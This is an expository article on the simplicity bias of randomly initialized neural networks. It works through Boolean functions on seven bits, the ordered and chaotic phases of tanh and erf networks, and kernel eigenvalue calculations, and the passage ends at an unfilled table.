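# Neural networks that lose their bias toward simple functions when initial weights are large

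## Random networks, simple functions and the test that large weights provide

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each result. Training starts with random weights. An algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the error on a few training examples. The goal is good performance on examples outside the training set, which is called generalization.

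Why neural networks generalize so well has been an open question for decades. A typical network has far more weights than training examples, so classical learning theory suggests it should memorize those examples and fail on new ones. The statistician Leo Breiman included the puzzle in a 1995 list of the field's unanswered questions. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave it its modern form in 2016, when they trained an image classifier on pictures with random labels and it memorized all of them. The same kind of network trained on true labels also works on new pictures, and its size doesn't explain why.

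One proposed explanation for why neural networks generalize is that random weights mostly produce simple functions. If the rules behind real data are also simple, a training algorithm that finds more or less any function fitting the data will usually find one that generalizes. Other researchers credit gradient descent itself. The two explanations are hard to separate using ordinary networks, because their random functions stay simple almost regardless of how the weights are set. But networks with an S-shaped activation function, such as tanh or erf, lose most of their preference for simple functions when they have large random weights and enough layers. Researchers can then train these networks and see whether they still generalize.

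### Functions on seven bits

The cleanest setting for studying this is one where the possible functions can be counted, such as the Boolean functions on seven bits. Each function takes seven zeros or ones and returns a single zero or one. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so listing a function's outputs with the inputs in numerical order gives a string of 128 binary digits. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A network with seven inputs and one output computes one of these functions when positive outputs count as 1 and all others as 0.

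Every setting of the weights and biases gives exactly one function, while a great many settings give the same one. This many-to-one correspondence is the parameter-function map. Draw the weights at random and the map yields a probability for each function:

P(f) = the probability that a network with random weights computes f.

P(f) is the Bayesian prior over functions, meaning the probability of each function f before any data are seen. If the map from parameters to functions made every function equally likely, each would have P(f) = 2⁻¹²⁸, and in practice no function would appear twice among randomly sampled networks.

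In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons and the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They drew its weights at random up to 10¹⁰ times and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up repeatedly. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the curve followed Zipf's law, with the function at rank r having probability 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸) and no constant to adjust. Extended to the last rank, the law implies that P(f) spans about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since 10¹⁰ samples cannot reveal probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰, but the law fits well over the range they could sample. Using other distributions for the random weights hardly changed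 the curve.

The frequent functions were also simple ones. The group's main measure of simplicity was Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which comes from a compression method of 1976. The algorithm reads a string from one end and builds a dictionary of the distinct patterns it meets; a repetitive string needs few entries and a patternless one needs many. If N is the number of entries, then

K(f) = log₂(128) · [N(string read forwards) + N(string read backwards)] / 2,

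except that the two constant strings receive the value log₂(128) = 7. The measure has a known flaw at the top of its range, where it stretches. Among 10⁸ random strings of length 128 the highest value was 179, which is more bits than it takes to write the string out. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave the same picture, so the result does not hang on this one.

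Algorithmic information theory offers a reason to expect it. Suppose an output of some map turns up with probability p. Anyone who knows the map can name that output with a code word of about log₂(1/p) bits, so if the map has a short description, a likely output has one too. Complex outputs therefore cannot be likely. In symbols,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the map and not on f. Two limits of this bound matter later. It is only an upper bound, and some simple functions sit far below it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found that the pattern 1001 repeated eight times, a function on five bits, never appeared in 10⁸ random networks. And the argument does not prove that a given map has any bias. It gives the shape the bias will take if there is one, and among its conditions is that the map should not turn out mainly pseudorandom strings. A network that scrambles its inputs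 thoroughly enough is a candidate for breaking that condition.

### From the prior to generalization

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew a large conclusion from the small network. In the prior-based account, networks generalize mainly because P(f) favours simple functions and real data are simple. The link between the two is an assumption about training. Let S be a training set, and suppose that training ends on each function that fits S about as often as random sampling of weights would, had one thrown away every draw that got a label wrong. Then

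P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) for every f that fits S, and zero for the rest,

where P(S) is the probability that a random network happens to get the whole training set right. Bayesian statisticians call this the posterior. Training strikes out the functions that disagree with the data and leaves the proportions among the others as the prior had them.

A theorem of the PAC-Bayes type, which bounds the error on new examples in terms of a prior, makes the benefit exact. With m training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of them, a learner that samples from this posterior has an expected error ε on new examples that satisfies

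−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

With 64 training examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 0.24 if the probability P(S) that a random network fits the training set is one in ten thousand. Under a uniform prior, P(S) is 2⁻⁶⁴ and the bound is 0.56, which is worse than random guessing.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about training, and the evidence for that assumption is mixed. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested it on the seven-bit network and found that trained networks arrived at particular functions about as often as the Bayesian calculation implied, with some scatter. Plain SGD did not reach zero training error on the task, so they used two substitutes, one of them a variant that concentrates on the examples the network currently gets wrong. The agreement was also much worse when they used smaller weights in the Bayesian calculation. *Estimating the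 Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) supports the assumption, reporting that networks that overfit occupy smaller regions of weight space than networks that generalize. *Deep lifts* (2026) gives a more qualified account, summarizing the earlier experiments as showing that the prior captures a significant component of the bias seen under SGD.

The most direct check is to draw random weights, without gradient descent, until a network fits the data, and then test that network. Peleg and Hein did this with up to 32 training images and got networks that generalized worse than those trained with SGD. Another group, using methods from molecular simulation and much more data, found random solutions about as good as trained ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimated how many weight settings of a network with two-valued weights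 reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Across training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, the advantage of gradient learning generally shrank as the data grew. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved for a simplified model that random draws generalize better as the model gets deeper, but not as it gets wider. So the prior probably explains much of the generalization when data are plentiful. With few examples the optimizer also contributes, and this may well be true of the seven-bit problem, which has only 128 examples.

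### Weight variance and the two phases

A proper test of the account changes the prior and as little else as possible, which can be done by changing the scale of the random weights. Initialization schemes usually draw each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of neurons in the preceding layer. Dividing by N keeps the total input to a neuron about the same size however wide that layer is. Biases come from a Gaussian with variance σ_b². Together with the activation function and the depth, σ_w² and σ_b² determine how a wide random network transforms its inputs.

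Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked this out by following two inputs through the layers and tracking the correlation between the signals they produce. In a wide network the length of each signal settles quickly, often within four layers. The correlation moves more slowly, over about twenty. Where it ends up depends on one quantity,

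χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q · z)²],

in which φ′ is the slope of the activation function, q is the settled squared length of the signal per neuron, and z is a standard Gaussian variable. It is the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical signals, on average. When χ is below 1, different inputs grow more alike from layer to layer until the network can barely tell them apart. This is the ordered phase. When χ is above 1, nearby inputs drift apart, and this is the chaotic phase. The boundary at χ = 1 is the edge of chaos, which for tanh networks without biases lies at σ_w = 1.

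The network adds the same biases for every input, which makes the signals from different inputs more alike. Large weights push tanh neurons into the flat ends of the curve, where they act almost like switches, so a small difference between two inputs flips some of them completely. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) describes the same transition through the resting points of the correlation. In the ordered phase the only resting point is perfect correlation, which becomes unstable in the chaotic phase as a second resting point appears below it.

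ReLU does not level off at large positive inputs, and ReLU networks do not become chaotic in the same way. Multiplying every weight in a ReLU network without biases by the same positive number changes the size of the output but not its sign, so the Boolean function stays the same. Depth does not weaken the bias towards simple functions in these networks either. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that, in infinitely wide ReLU networks, adding layers strengthens the bias towards functions that give nearly all inputs the same answer.

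### Two kernels for very wide networks

Sampling networks one at a time gives little information about functions with probabilities like 10⁻³⁰. A better method exists for very wide networks, because as the layers widen, a random network's outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, which is completely determined by its covariances. The function that gives the covariance between the outputs on inputs x and x′ is called the conjugate kernel (CK) or, in many papers, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. For seven-bit inputs, it is a 128 by 128 table, and P(f) is the probability that a Gaussian vector with those covariances has the signs that f prescribes.

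Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, give the recipe for computing it layer by layer. With n₀ input bits and activation function φ,

Σ¹(x, x′) = σ_w² (x · x′)/n₀ + σ_b²

Σˡ(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)] + σ_b²

where u and v are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from the previous layer's kernel at x and x′. The kernel of the last layer is the CK. For erf the average has a closed form, so one can follow a case by hand. Write the bits as −1 and +1 and take two inputs that differ in one place out of seven. With σ_w² = 4 and no biases, which is a chaotic setting, the kernel starts at 4 for each input with itself and 2.86 for the pair, a correlation of 0.71. One application of the second line brings the correlation down to 0.63. With σ_w² = σ_b² = 1, an ordered setting, the same step takes it up from 0.86 to 0.93.

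The CK describes networks nobody has trained, or networks in which only the last layer learns. Training every layer brings in a second kernel. If the weights move only a little from their starting point, the change in the output is close to linear in the change in the weights, and the network then learns like a fixed kernel method. The kernel in question is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how far a small training step on the example x′ moves the output at x, and its recursion starts from Θ¹ = Σ¹ and continues

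Θˡ(x, x′) = Σˡ(x, x′) + σ_w² Θˡ⁻¹(x, x′) · E[φ′(u) φ′(v)].

Training in which the weights barely move is called lazy training. Its opposite is feature learning, in which the network's internal representations change substantially. Neither kernel captures feature learning.

Kernels have eigenvalues, and for a random function these have a concrete meaning. One can split the CK into fixed patterns u₁, u₂, and so on, each a function on the 128 inputs, with an eigenvalue λ attached to each. A random network's output is then

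√λ₁ · ω₁u₁ + √λ₂ · ω₂u₂ + …

where the ω are independent standard Gaussian numbers. An eigenvalue is thus the variance of the amount of its pattern that a random function contains. On the ±1 inputs the patterns are known in advance. Yang and Salman proved that they are the products of subsets of the bits, for every fully connected network, and that the eigenvalue depends only on how many bits the product contains. That number is the degree. Any Boolean function is a sum of such products. The majority vote of three bits, for instance, is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3. Low degree counts as simple.

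Seven input bits give 128 products but only eight eigenvalues, one for each degree from 0 to 7. If the degree-0 eigenvalue is much larger than the others, random networks are nearly constant, so the all-zeros and all-ones strings come up repeatedly. If all eight are equal, the outputs on the 128 inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, so every function has probability 2⁻¹²⁸. According to Yang and Salman's calculations, deep erf networks with large weights are close to this second case.

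### What the test can and cannot decide

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this account experimentally on trained networks. Their co-authors include Louis and Valle-Pérez, who proposed the account. They acknowledge that the earlier evidence was weak because nobody had been able to change the bias towards simplicity by much, so some other property of the networks could have produced the good performance. Adjusting σ_w changes this bias in a tanh network.

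With an exactly uniform prior and 64 training examples, every way of labelling the other 64 inputs is equally probable, so a learner that samples from the posterior gets half of them wrong on average, whatever the target function (the function that generated the labels). A learner whose prior favours simple functions does better when the target is simple. It cannot do better on every target, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners perform equally when averaged over all possible targets. A network with small weights should therefore beat a network with large weights on simple targets, and the gap should close as the targets become more complex.

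How much the prior must flatten to cause trouble depends on how many functions there are at each complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the relevant quantity is the complexity prior P(K), the total probability of all functions of complexity K. If P(f) falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two trends cancel and P(K) is level. If P(f) falls as 2^(−0.8K), it still strongly favors any one simple function over any one complex function, but P(K) rises by a factor of about a million over 100 bits of complexity. The account can therefore predict trouble even when the prior is not uniform.

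A network with a near-uniform prior that still generalized well on simple targets would count against the account, since training would have to be supplying the preference for simplicity that the prior lacked. How strongly it would count is open to argument. A defender could reply that practical networks do start with a biased prior and that the experiment only shows a second route to the same result. But the defender would then have to give up the claim that the prior is the main cause, unless they could also show that training works differently in the two cases. The 2018 mathematics does not settle the matter in advance, because the PAC-Bayes theorem gives only an upper bound on error, and a bound of 0.56 is compatible with an error of zero. Valle Pérez and colleagues noted that they had yet to explore the converse, that small bias implies bad generalization.

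The account predicts the opposite result, worse generalization with large weights, but there are several other possible causes. One is output scale. Large weights make a network begin with large random outputs on every input. Training corrects these on the training examples but may leave much of them in place elsewhere, which causes errors whatever kind of function the prior favours. Another is that large weights can make optimization hard. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from initial weights of many sizes. At the large settings, a nine-layer network typically still fitted its training data but generalized poorly, while networks of 56 and 110 layers increasingly failed to train well at all. A third is lazy training, in which large weights need only a small relative change to fit the data, so the network may never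 learn features that would have helped it.

The gap also closes on complex targets, but this doesn't rule out these possibilities, because both networks are already near 0.5 there and a network with almost any defect would do equally badly. Better evidence would come from experiments that hold the output scale fixed while changing σ_w in the hidden layers, or that compare the trained network with a Bayesian calculation from the same prior, which has no optimizer that could fail.

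*Solomonoff induction* (2026), discussing Mingard and colleagues' paper, points out that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every predictor has a simplicity bias of some kind. The statement that networks prefer simple functions therefore has almost no content on its own. It gains content when the measure of simplicity is fixed before anyone looks at the network, as LZ complexity and degree are, and when the targets that are simple by that measure turn out to be the ones on which a flatter prior does harm.

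## Eigenvalues of random erf networks on seven-bit inputs

Writing the bits as −1 and +1 gives every input the same length, since x · x = 7 for all 128 of them. Yang and Salman build their calculation on this. The recursion for the conjugate kernel (CK) uses only the previous layer's values for each input with itself and for the pair. On inputs of equal length, the kernel at any depth therefore depends on x and x′ only through x · x′, which amounts to the number of bits in which they differ. So one can write

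K(x, x′) = Φ(x · x′ / 7)

for some function Φ of a single number. Two seven-bit inputs can differ in zero to seven places, so Φ matters at only eight points: 1, 5/7, 3/7, 1/7 and their negatives. Eight numbers fix the whole 128 by 128 table.

### The Fourier basis and the formula for μ_k

Let χ_S(x) be the product of the bits x_i with i in the set S, so that the empty set gives the constant function 1 and the set {1, 4} gives x₁x₄. The average of χ_S χ_T over all inputs is 1 if S = T and 0 otherwise, because a bit that belongs to only one of the sets is +1 and −1 equally often. The 128 functions χ_S are therefore orthogonal, and since the cube has 128 points, every function on it is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The degree of χ_S, which is the number of bits in S, is analogous to frequency in ordinary Fourier analysis. The function x₁ changes only when the first bit flips, whereas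 the product of all seven bits changes sign when any single bit flips.

To see why these products are the kernel's eigenfunctions, apply the kernel to χ_S by averaging K(y, x) χ_S(x) over x. Let z be the bit-by-bit product of x and y, so that z_i is +1 where the two inputs agree and −1 where they differ. The kernel depends only on how many places agree, so K(y, x) = K(1, z), where 1 stands for the input whose bits are all +1. Also x_i = z_i y_i, so χ_S(x) = χ_S(z) χ_S(y). As x runs over the cube, so does z. Hence

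average over x of K(y, x) χ_S(x) = χ_S(y) · [average over z of K(1, z) χ_S(z)].

The bracket does not involve y, so it is the eigenvalue. Reordering the bits leaves K(1, z) unchanged, so the eigenvalue depends only on the size k of S. The argument does not rely on erf or on depth, and it also covers the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It does need the symmetry between bits. A network with larger initial weights on some input bits than on others would have different eigenvalues for sets of the same size.

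Grouping the inputs z by the number r of bits equal to −1 turns the bracket into a short sum. For d input bits,

μ_k = 2⁻ᵈ Σ_r C_r Φ(1 − 2r/d),

where C_r is the coefficient of tʳ in the polynomial (1 − t)ᵏ(1 + t)ᵈ⁻ᵏ. The polynomial does the bookkeeping for signs, because a −1 at a position inside S flips the sign of χ_S(z) and a −1 outside S leaves it alone.

Since an eigenvalue is the variance of its product's coefficient in a random network's output, the products of degree k together contribute their number times μ_k to the output's variance, which is Φ(1) at every input. Yang and Salman call this contribution, taken as a proportion, the fractional variance:

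fractional variance of degree k = (d choose k) · μ_k / Φ(1).

Each eigenvalue belongs to one product of input bits, while a fractional variance covers all the products of one degree. Seven bits give 35 products of degree 3 and one of degree 7, so a degree with many products can hold most of the variance even if each product has a small eigenvalue.

### Three bits by hand

The calculation is small enough on three bits to do on paper. Suppose Φ is odd, meaning Φ(−c) = −Φ(c), which is the case for an erf network without biases. Divide the kernel by a constant so that Φ(1) = 1. This changes the size of the outputs and not their signs, so the Boolean functions stay as they were. Only one unknown number is left, Φ(1/3), the correlation between the outputs on two inputs that differ in one bit. For k = 1 the polynomial is (1 − t)(1 + t)² = 1 + t − t² − t³, and for k = 3 it is (1 − t)³ = 1 − 3t +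 3t² − t³. Putting in the values gives

μ₁ = (1 + Φ(1/3)) / 4 and μ₃ = (1 − 3Φ(1/3)) / 4,

while μ₀ and μ₂ vanish. The three products of degree 1 and the one product of degree 3 together account for 3μ₁ + μ₃ = 1, as they should.

For erf, one layer of the CK recursion turns a kernel K into

σ_w² · (2/π) arcsin( K(x, x′) / √((K(x, x) + ½)(K(x′, x′) + ½)) ) + σ_b².

When the weights are very large, the two 1/2 terms under the square root become negligible, erf acts as a step function from −1 to +1, and each layer without biases maps a correlation c to (2/π) arcsin c. Applying this map repeatedly from 1/3 gives the following correlations.

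| Hidden layers | Φ(1/3) | μ₁ | μ₃ | Degree 1 share | Degree 3 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.304 | 0.088 | 91% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.285 | 0.146 | 85% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.272 | 0.183 | 82% | 18% |
| limit | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 75% | 25% |

Both eigenvalues approach 1/4, and equal eigenvalues make every odd function equally likely. The shares of degrees 1 and 3 do not become equal, because degree 1 has three products and degree 3 has one.

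Three-bit inputs show how this affects Boolean functions. There are 16 odd Boolean functions of three bits: six that copy or negate one bit, eight majority votes in which some of the bits may be negated, and the product x₁x₂x₃ with its negative. The product is the only one that equals +1 on all four of the inputs (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). A network with no hidden layer is linear, and these inputs sum to zero, so its four outputs also sum to zero and cannot all be positive. It therefore never computes x₁x₂x₃. With one hidden layer of infinite weights, the four outputs have pairwise correlation −0.216 and are all positive about 1.6% of the time. With three hidden layers, the probability is about 4.2%. In the limit of infinite depth, the four outputs are independent and the probability is 1/16, or 6.25%, the same as for every other odd function.

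Correlations shrink more slowly with weights of ordinary size than with infinite weights. For two seven-bit inputs that differ in one bit, a layer with σ_w² = 4 lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.63, while a layer with infinite weights would lower it to 0.51.

### Random networks with two hidden layers

Yang and Salman checked the simplicity bias directly by repeating the sampling experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues with the same small architecture. They drew only 10⁴ networks for each setting and added erf networks at several weight variances. A single function accounted for more than 10% of the ReLU samples. Repeats became rarer among the erf networks as σ_w² increased, and no function appeared twice at σ_w² = 4.

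The eigenvalues explain the ReLU result almost completely. At σ_w² = σ_b² = 2, Yang and Salman found that constant functions account for more than 80% of the variance. The recursion gives 84% for degree 0 and 13% for degree 1. Even two inputs that differ in all seven bits have outputs with a correlation of 0.73. The output of a typical random ReLU network is therefore a constant plus a small term that varies with the input, and its sign is often the same for every input.

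For erf at σ_w² = 4 without biases, the same arithmetic gives 77% of the variance to degree 1, 19% to degree 3, 4% to degree 5 and 0.1% to degree 7. The eigenvalue for a single bit is nearly ninety times that for the product of all seven. So by the measure that Yang and Salman use, this network is still quite strongly biased toward simple functions, although its sample contained no repeats. Their explanation for the lack of repeats is that the variance of degree 1 is spread over seven products, whereas the variance of degree 0 sits on one. Two random constants agree in sign half the time, but two random linear functions with a disturbance added seldom agree in sign on all 128 inputs.

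The absence of repeats is therefore weak evidence of a flat prior. A sample of 10⁴ networks contains about 5 × 10⁷ pairs. The collision probability, which is the probability that two random networks compute the same function, equals the sum of P(f)² over all functions. If it were 6 × 10⁻⁸, the sample would contain three repeats on average and none about 5% of the time. The collision probability is thus probably below about 10⁻⁷, but under a uniform prior over all Boolean functions it would be 2⁻¹²⁸. A prior spread evenly over only a billion functions would also usually produce no repeats. A single favoured function with probability 10⁻⁵ would probably go undetected too, since it has less than a 1% chance of appearing twice in 10⁴ draws.

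A sample of 10¹⁰ networks, the largest that Valle Pérez and colleagues drew, would be a much better test of whether the prior is flat for networks without biases. The sample contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and there are 2⁶⁴ odd functions, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If these were all equally likely, the sample should contain two or three repeats. Several hundred repeats would mean the prior was still far from flat.

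### Thirty-two layers

The argument for a nearly uniform prior relies on the kernel calculation, mainly its result for deep networks. For an erf network with 32 layers, σ_w² = 4 and no biases, Yang and Salman found that all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. They describe the random output as white noise on the space of odd functions, because its values on any 64 inputs are independent and have equal variance, provided no two of the inputs are opposites. When only the sign of the output is kept, every odd Boolean function is therefore equally likely.

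The equality is not exact at 32 hidden layers, though it looks exact on the logarithmic scale of the paper's plot. The recursion gives a degree 1 eigenvalue about 5% above the degree 7 one, which could still matter if the difference accumulated over many inputs. When correlations are weak, a first-order expansion of the Gaussian probabilities gives the ratio of P(f) to its average over odd functions. By this estimate, the function x₁, among the most favoured, is a little more than twice as likely as the average, and the product of all seven bits is around 15% less likely. Compared with the 39 orders of magnitude for the ReLU network, this spread of less than a factor of three is small enough to treat the distribution as flat for nearly any purpose, and it disappears in the limit of infinite depth.

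Mingard and colleagues, who defend the prior-based account, accept the result. They say it shows that the simplicity bias starts to disappear when networks with erf or tanh activations enter the chaotic phase, which happens above a certain weight variance as the depth grows. For erf without biases, the threshold is σ_w² = π/4, about 0.79. The two-layer network at σ_w² = 4 is deep in the chaotic phase but still keeps 77% of its variance in linear functions. Past the threshold, the prior flattens as layers are added, so how flat it is in a particular network depends on the depth.

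### Why only odd functions appear

Erf is an odd function, meaning erf(−u) = −erf(u). If a network has no biases, reversing the sign of its input therefore reverses the sign of every signal inside it, including the output. This holds exactly, at any width and for any weights. The 64 outputs on one half of the cube determine the other 64, so the network can compute 2⁶⁴ functions instead of 2¹²⁸, and the eigenvalues of even degree vanish. Some simple functions therefore have probability zero, including constant functions, x₁x₂ and the logical AND of two bits.

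Yang and Salman therefore speak of a complete lack of simplicity bias "modulo the oddness constraint". This constraint affects learning. Suppose a learner samples from the posterior of a prior that is uniform over odd functions, the target function is odd, and the training set contains 64 of the 128 inputs. For any unseen input, the training set contains its opposite with probability 64/127, in which case the learner's prediction is certain to be correct. Otherwise the prediction is random. The expected error on unseen inputs is therefore close to 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a prior uniform over all functions. If the target is not odd, the learner may be unable to fit the training data, because an odd function cannot give two opposite inputs the same label. An experiment that flattens the prior by using large weights and no biases therefore makes some targets easier to learn and others impossible,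 for reasons unrelated to simplicity. Including biases removes the restriction, but it also makes the outputs on different inputs more similar, which restores some preference for constant functions.

The coding of the bits matters in a similar way. Valle Pérez and colleagues used inputs of zeros and ones. A bit in {0, 1} equals ½(x + 1) for a bit x in {−1, +1}, so the zero-one coding divides the variance of the first layer's weights by four and adds a term to each neuron that is the same for every input, like a bias term. This coding should favour low degrees more. Yang and Salman reran their experiments with it and saw the same pattern: a strong bias toward simple functions for ReLU, one that weakened for erf as σ_w² grew, and none for the erf network with 32 layers.

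### The ordering that large weights cannot reverse

A flat prior is the extreme case, and it raises the possibility that some other setting could go further and make complex functions more likely than simple ones. Yang and Salman proved that, in terms of eigenvalues, none can. For the CK or NTK of any fully connected network on the cube,

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

The proof has two steps. The first is to show that Φ has a power series Φ(c) = a₀ + a₁c + a₂c² + … with no negative coefficients. The first layer's kernel, σ_w²c + σ_b², has this form. Each activation function then contributes a series whose coefficients are squares, and substituting one series with nonnegative coefficients into another keeps the coefficients nonnegative. The NTK also requires adding and multiplying such series, which preserves this property too.

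The second step is to show that the ordering holds for each power cʳ on its own. Yang and Salman prove this by induction on the number of bits, but a random walk also makes it plausible. Since c is the average of the bits z_i, each term in the expansion of cʳ picks r positions in order, with repetition allowed. The eigenvalue μ_k of cʳ is the proportion of these choices that include every position in S an odd number of times and every other position an even number of times. This is also the probability that a walk on the corners of the cube, flipping one random bit at each step, is at one particular corner at distance k from its start after r steps. The walk is more likely to be at a given near corner than at a given far one, provided it can reach both in exactly r steps. On three bits with r = 3, for example, the probabilities are 7/27 for a corner at distance 1 and 6/27 for the corner at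 distance 3. Adding up the powers with nonnegative weights a_r keeps the order.

The theorem permits equality, which the deep erf network approaches, and it relates only degrees of the same parity. It also compares the eigenvalues of single products, not the total variance at each degree. With equal odd eigenvalues on seven bits, degree 3 holds 35/64 of the variance and degree 1 only 7/64, so most of the variance of a random function from such a network comes from products of three or more bits. Yang and Salman call the surviving bias very weak for these reasons. Still, changing the weight variance of a fully connected network can remove the preference for low degrees but cannot give the product of five particular bits a larger eigenvalue than the product of three. Experiments on trained networks can therefore use the weight variance to compare a biased prior with a flat one, but not with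 one biased toward complex functions.

### Trained networks on 128 bits

Yang and Salman also trained networks to test whether the eigenvalues predict which functions a network learns well. In a very wide network, the error on each Fourier product shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to that product's eigenvalue in the CK or NTK, as long as the training examples cover the whole cube. The largest eigenvalue limits the size of the training steps, because training diverges if the steps are too large. A network should therefore learn a target of degree k quickly when μ_k is large compared with the other eigenvalues. This reasoning led them to use fractional variance as an indicator.

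These experiments used 128 input bits instead of 7. The target was a sum of ten random products of the same degree k with random coefficients. Most of the networks used ReLU, and all were 1000 neurons wide. Training ran for 100,000 steps with 1000 newly drawn inputs each, so a network could see up to 10⁸ different examples. The score was the lowest of 100 validation losses measured during training. Because the networks had no fixed training set to memorize, the experiment measures how readily they learn a function from a nearly unlimited supply of data. The prior-based account concerns networks that fit a few examples perfectly when many functions remain compatible with those examples. Good agreement between kernel predictions and these results would therefore show that kernels describe training, but would leave open whether a flat prior damages generalization.

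For ReLU networks with 0 to 10 hidden layers and targets of degree 0 to 3, a higher fractional variance for the target's degree generally went with a lower validation loss, but the agreement was moderate. The relation changed with the degree and with whether all layers learned or only the last one, and Yang and Salman found no single clean curve.

The second prediction concerned depth. In the kernels, the depth at which degree k has its largest share of the variance increases with k, and beyond that depth the share falls. Erf networks with infinite weights show how this arises. As the number of input bits grows, the share of degree k approaches its coefficient in the kernel's power series divided by the sum of all the coefficients. With one hidden layer the series is that of (2/π) arcsin c, which gives 63.7% to degree 1, 10.6% to degree 3 and 4.8% to degree 5. With two hidden layers the shares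 are 40.5%, 9.5% and 4.9%, and with three they are 25.8%, 6.7% and 3.7%. Degree 1 has its largest share with no hidden layer, degree 3 with one and degree 5 with two. Each extra layer moves variance to higher degrees, so a given degree first gains from the one below it and then loses to the ones above.

Yang and Salman tested this by training the last layer of ReLU networks at each depth, with 100 random starts per setting. The best depth did increase with the degree of the target. So extra depth can hurt even when optimization is not the obstacle, and the harm is visible in the kernel before any training. At higher degrees the losses were large at every depth, and they left those cases out of the plot. The likely reason for the large losses is that, for a fixed degree k, the kernel's eigenvalue shrinks like 128⁻ᵏ. A single product of degree 3 then has an eigenvalue roughly a million times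 smaller than the constant function's, and 100,000 steps are too few to learn much of it.

The NTK usually gives high degrees a larger share of the variance than the CK does, and low degrees a smaller one, so training every layer should help with complex targets and training only the last layer should help with simple ones. The experiments used erf and ReLU networks with one to five hidden layers, σ_w² from 1 to 5 for erf, several bias variances and three learning rates, with one random start for each combination. Training only the last layer did meaningfully better only when the target was a constant.

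That result supports the prediction for ReLU, but not always for erf. In some erf settings the CK gives a degree a larger share of the variance than the NTK does, so training only the last layer should work better. Yang and Salman never observed this, and they did not explain why. Feature learning may be the reason, since a network 1000 neurons wide can still do it to some extent and neither kernel captures it. Yang and Salman conclude that fractional variance "is clearly just a rough indicator".

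## Why depth and large weights make the prior uniform

The eigenvalues of the 32-layer erf network are almost equal because every layer applies the same function to the correlation between two inputs. Applying that function repeatedly brings nearly every starting correlation to zero. Once the outputs on different inputs are uncorrelated, a random network is equally likely to produce any labelling of those inputs.

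### The map that each layer applies

Poole and colleagues describe a wide random network by two maps. The length map updates the squared length of a signal, measured per neuron:

q → σ_w² E[φ(√q · z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard Gaussian. For tanh without biases and with σ_w below 1, the only resting point is q = 0, and the network shrinks every input to nothing. Above σ_w = 1 that point becomes unstable and a positive resting point q* takes over, so short signals grow and long ones shrink. Any nonzero bias variance also keeps q* positive, since each layer injects fresh signal.

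Once the length has settled, the correlation map takes the correlation c between two signals in one layer to their correlation in the next:

f(c) = (σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²) / q*

Here u and v are Gaussians with variance q* and correlation c. Identical inputs stay identical, so f(1) = 1 for any settings. The slope of f at c = 1 is χ, so a pair with correlation 1 − ε leaves the layer with a correlation of about 1 − χε. In the chaotic phase, the correlation falls with each layer until it reaches the lower fixed point c*, where f(c*) = c*.

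Consider a network without biases whose activation function is odd, such as tanh or erf. When u and v are uncorrelated, the product of their activations averages to zero, so f(0) = 0. The map also has a power series with no negative coefficients, by the same argument that gave the ordering of the eigenvalues, so its graph bends upward between 0 and 1. Since the graph joins (0, 0) to (1, 1), its slope at (1, 1) must be above 1. The network is therefore chaotic whenever its signal does not decay to zero, and c* is 0.

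The boundary then lies where the signal stops shrinking to zero with depth. For very small signals, the activation function is nearly linear with slope φ′(0), so each layer multiplies q by about σ_w² φ′(0)². This factor passes 1 at σ_w² = 1/φ′(0)². Tanh has slope 1 at zero, so its boundary is σ_w = 1. Erf has slope 2/√π at zero, so its boundary is σ_w² = π/4, or about 0.79.

With biases the boundary becomes a curve. The slope of erf at u is (2/√π) exp(−u²), and the average of exp(−2qz²) is 1/√(1 + 4q), so

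χ = 4σ_w² / (π √(1 + 4q*)).

Setting χ = 1 fixes q* for each weight variance, and the length map then gives the bias variance that goes with it:

σ_b² = q* − ½ √(1 + 4q*) · arcsin(2q* / (1 + 2q*)).

| σ_w² | Bias variance at the edge of chaos (erf) |
|---|---|
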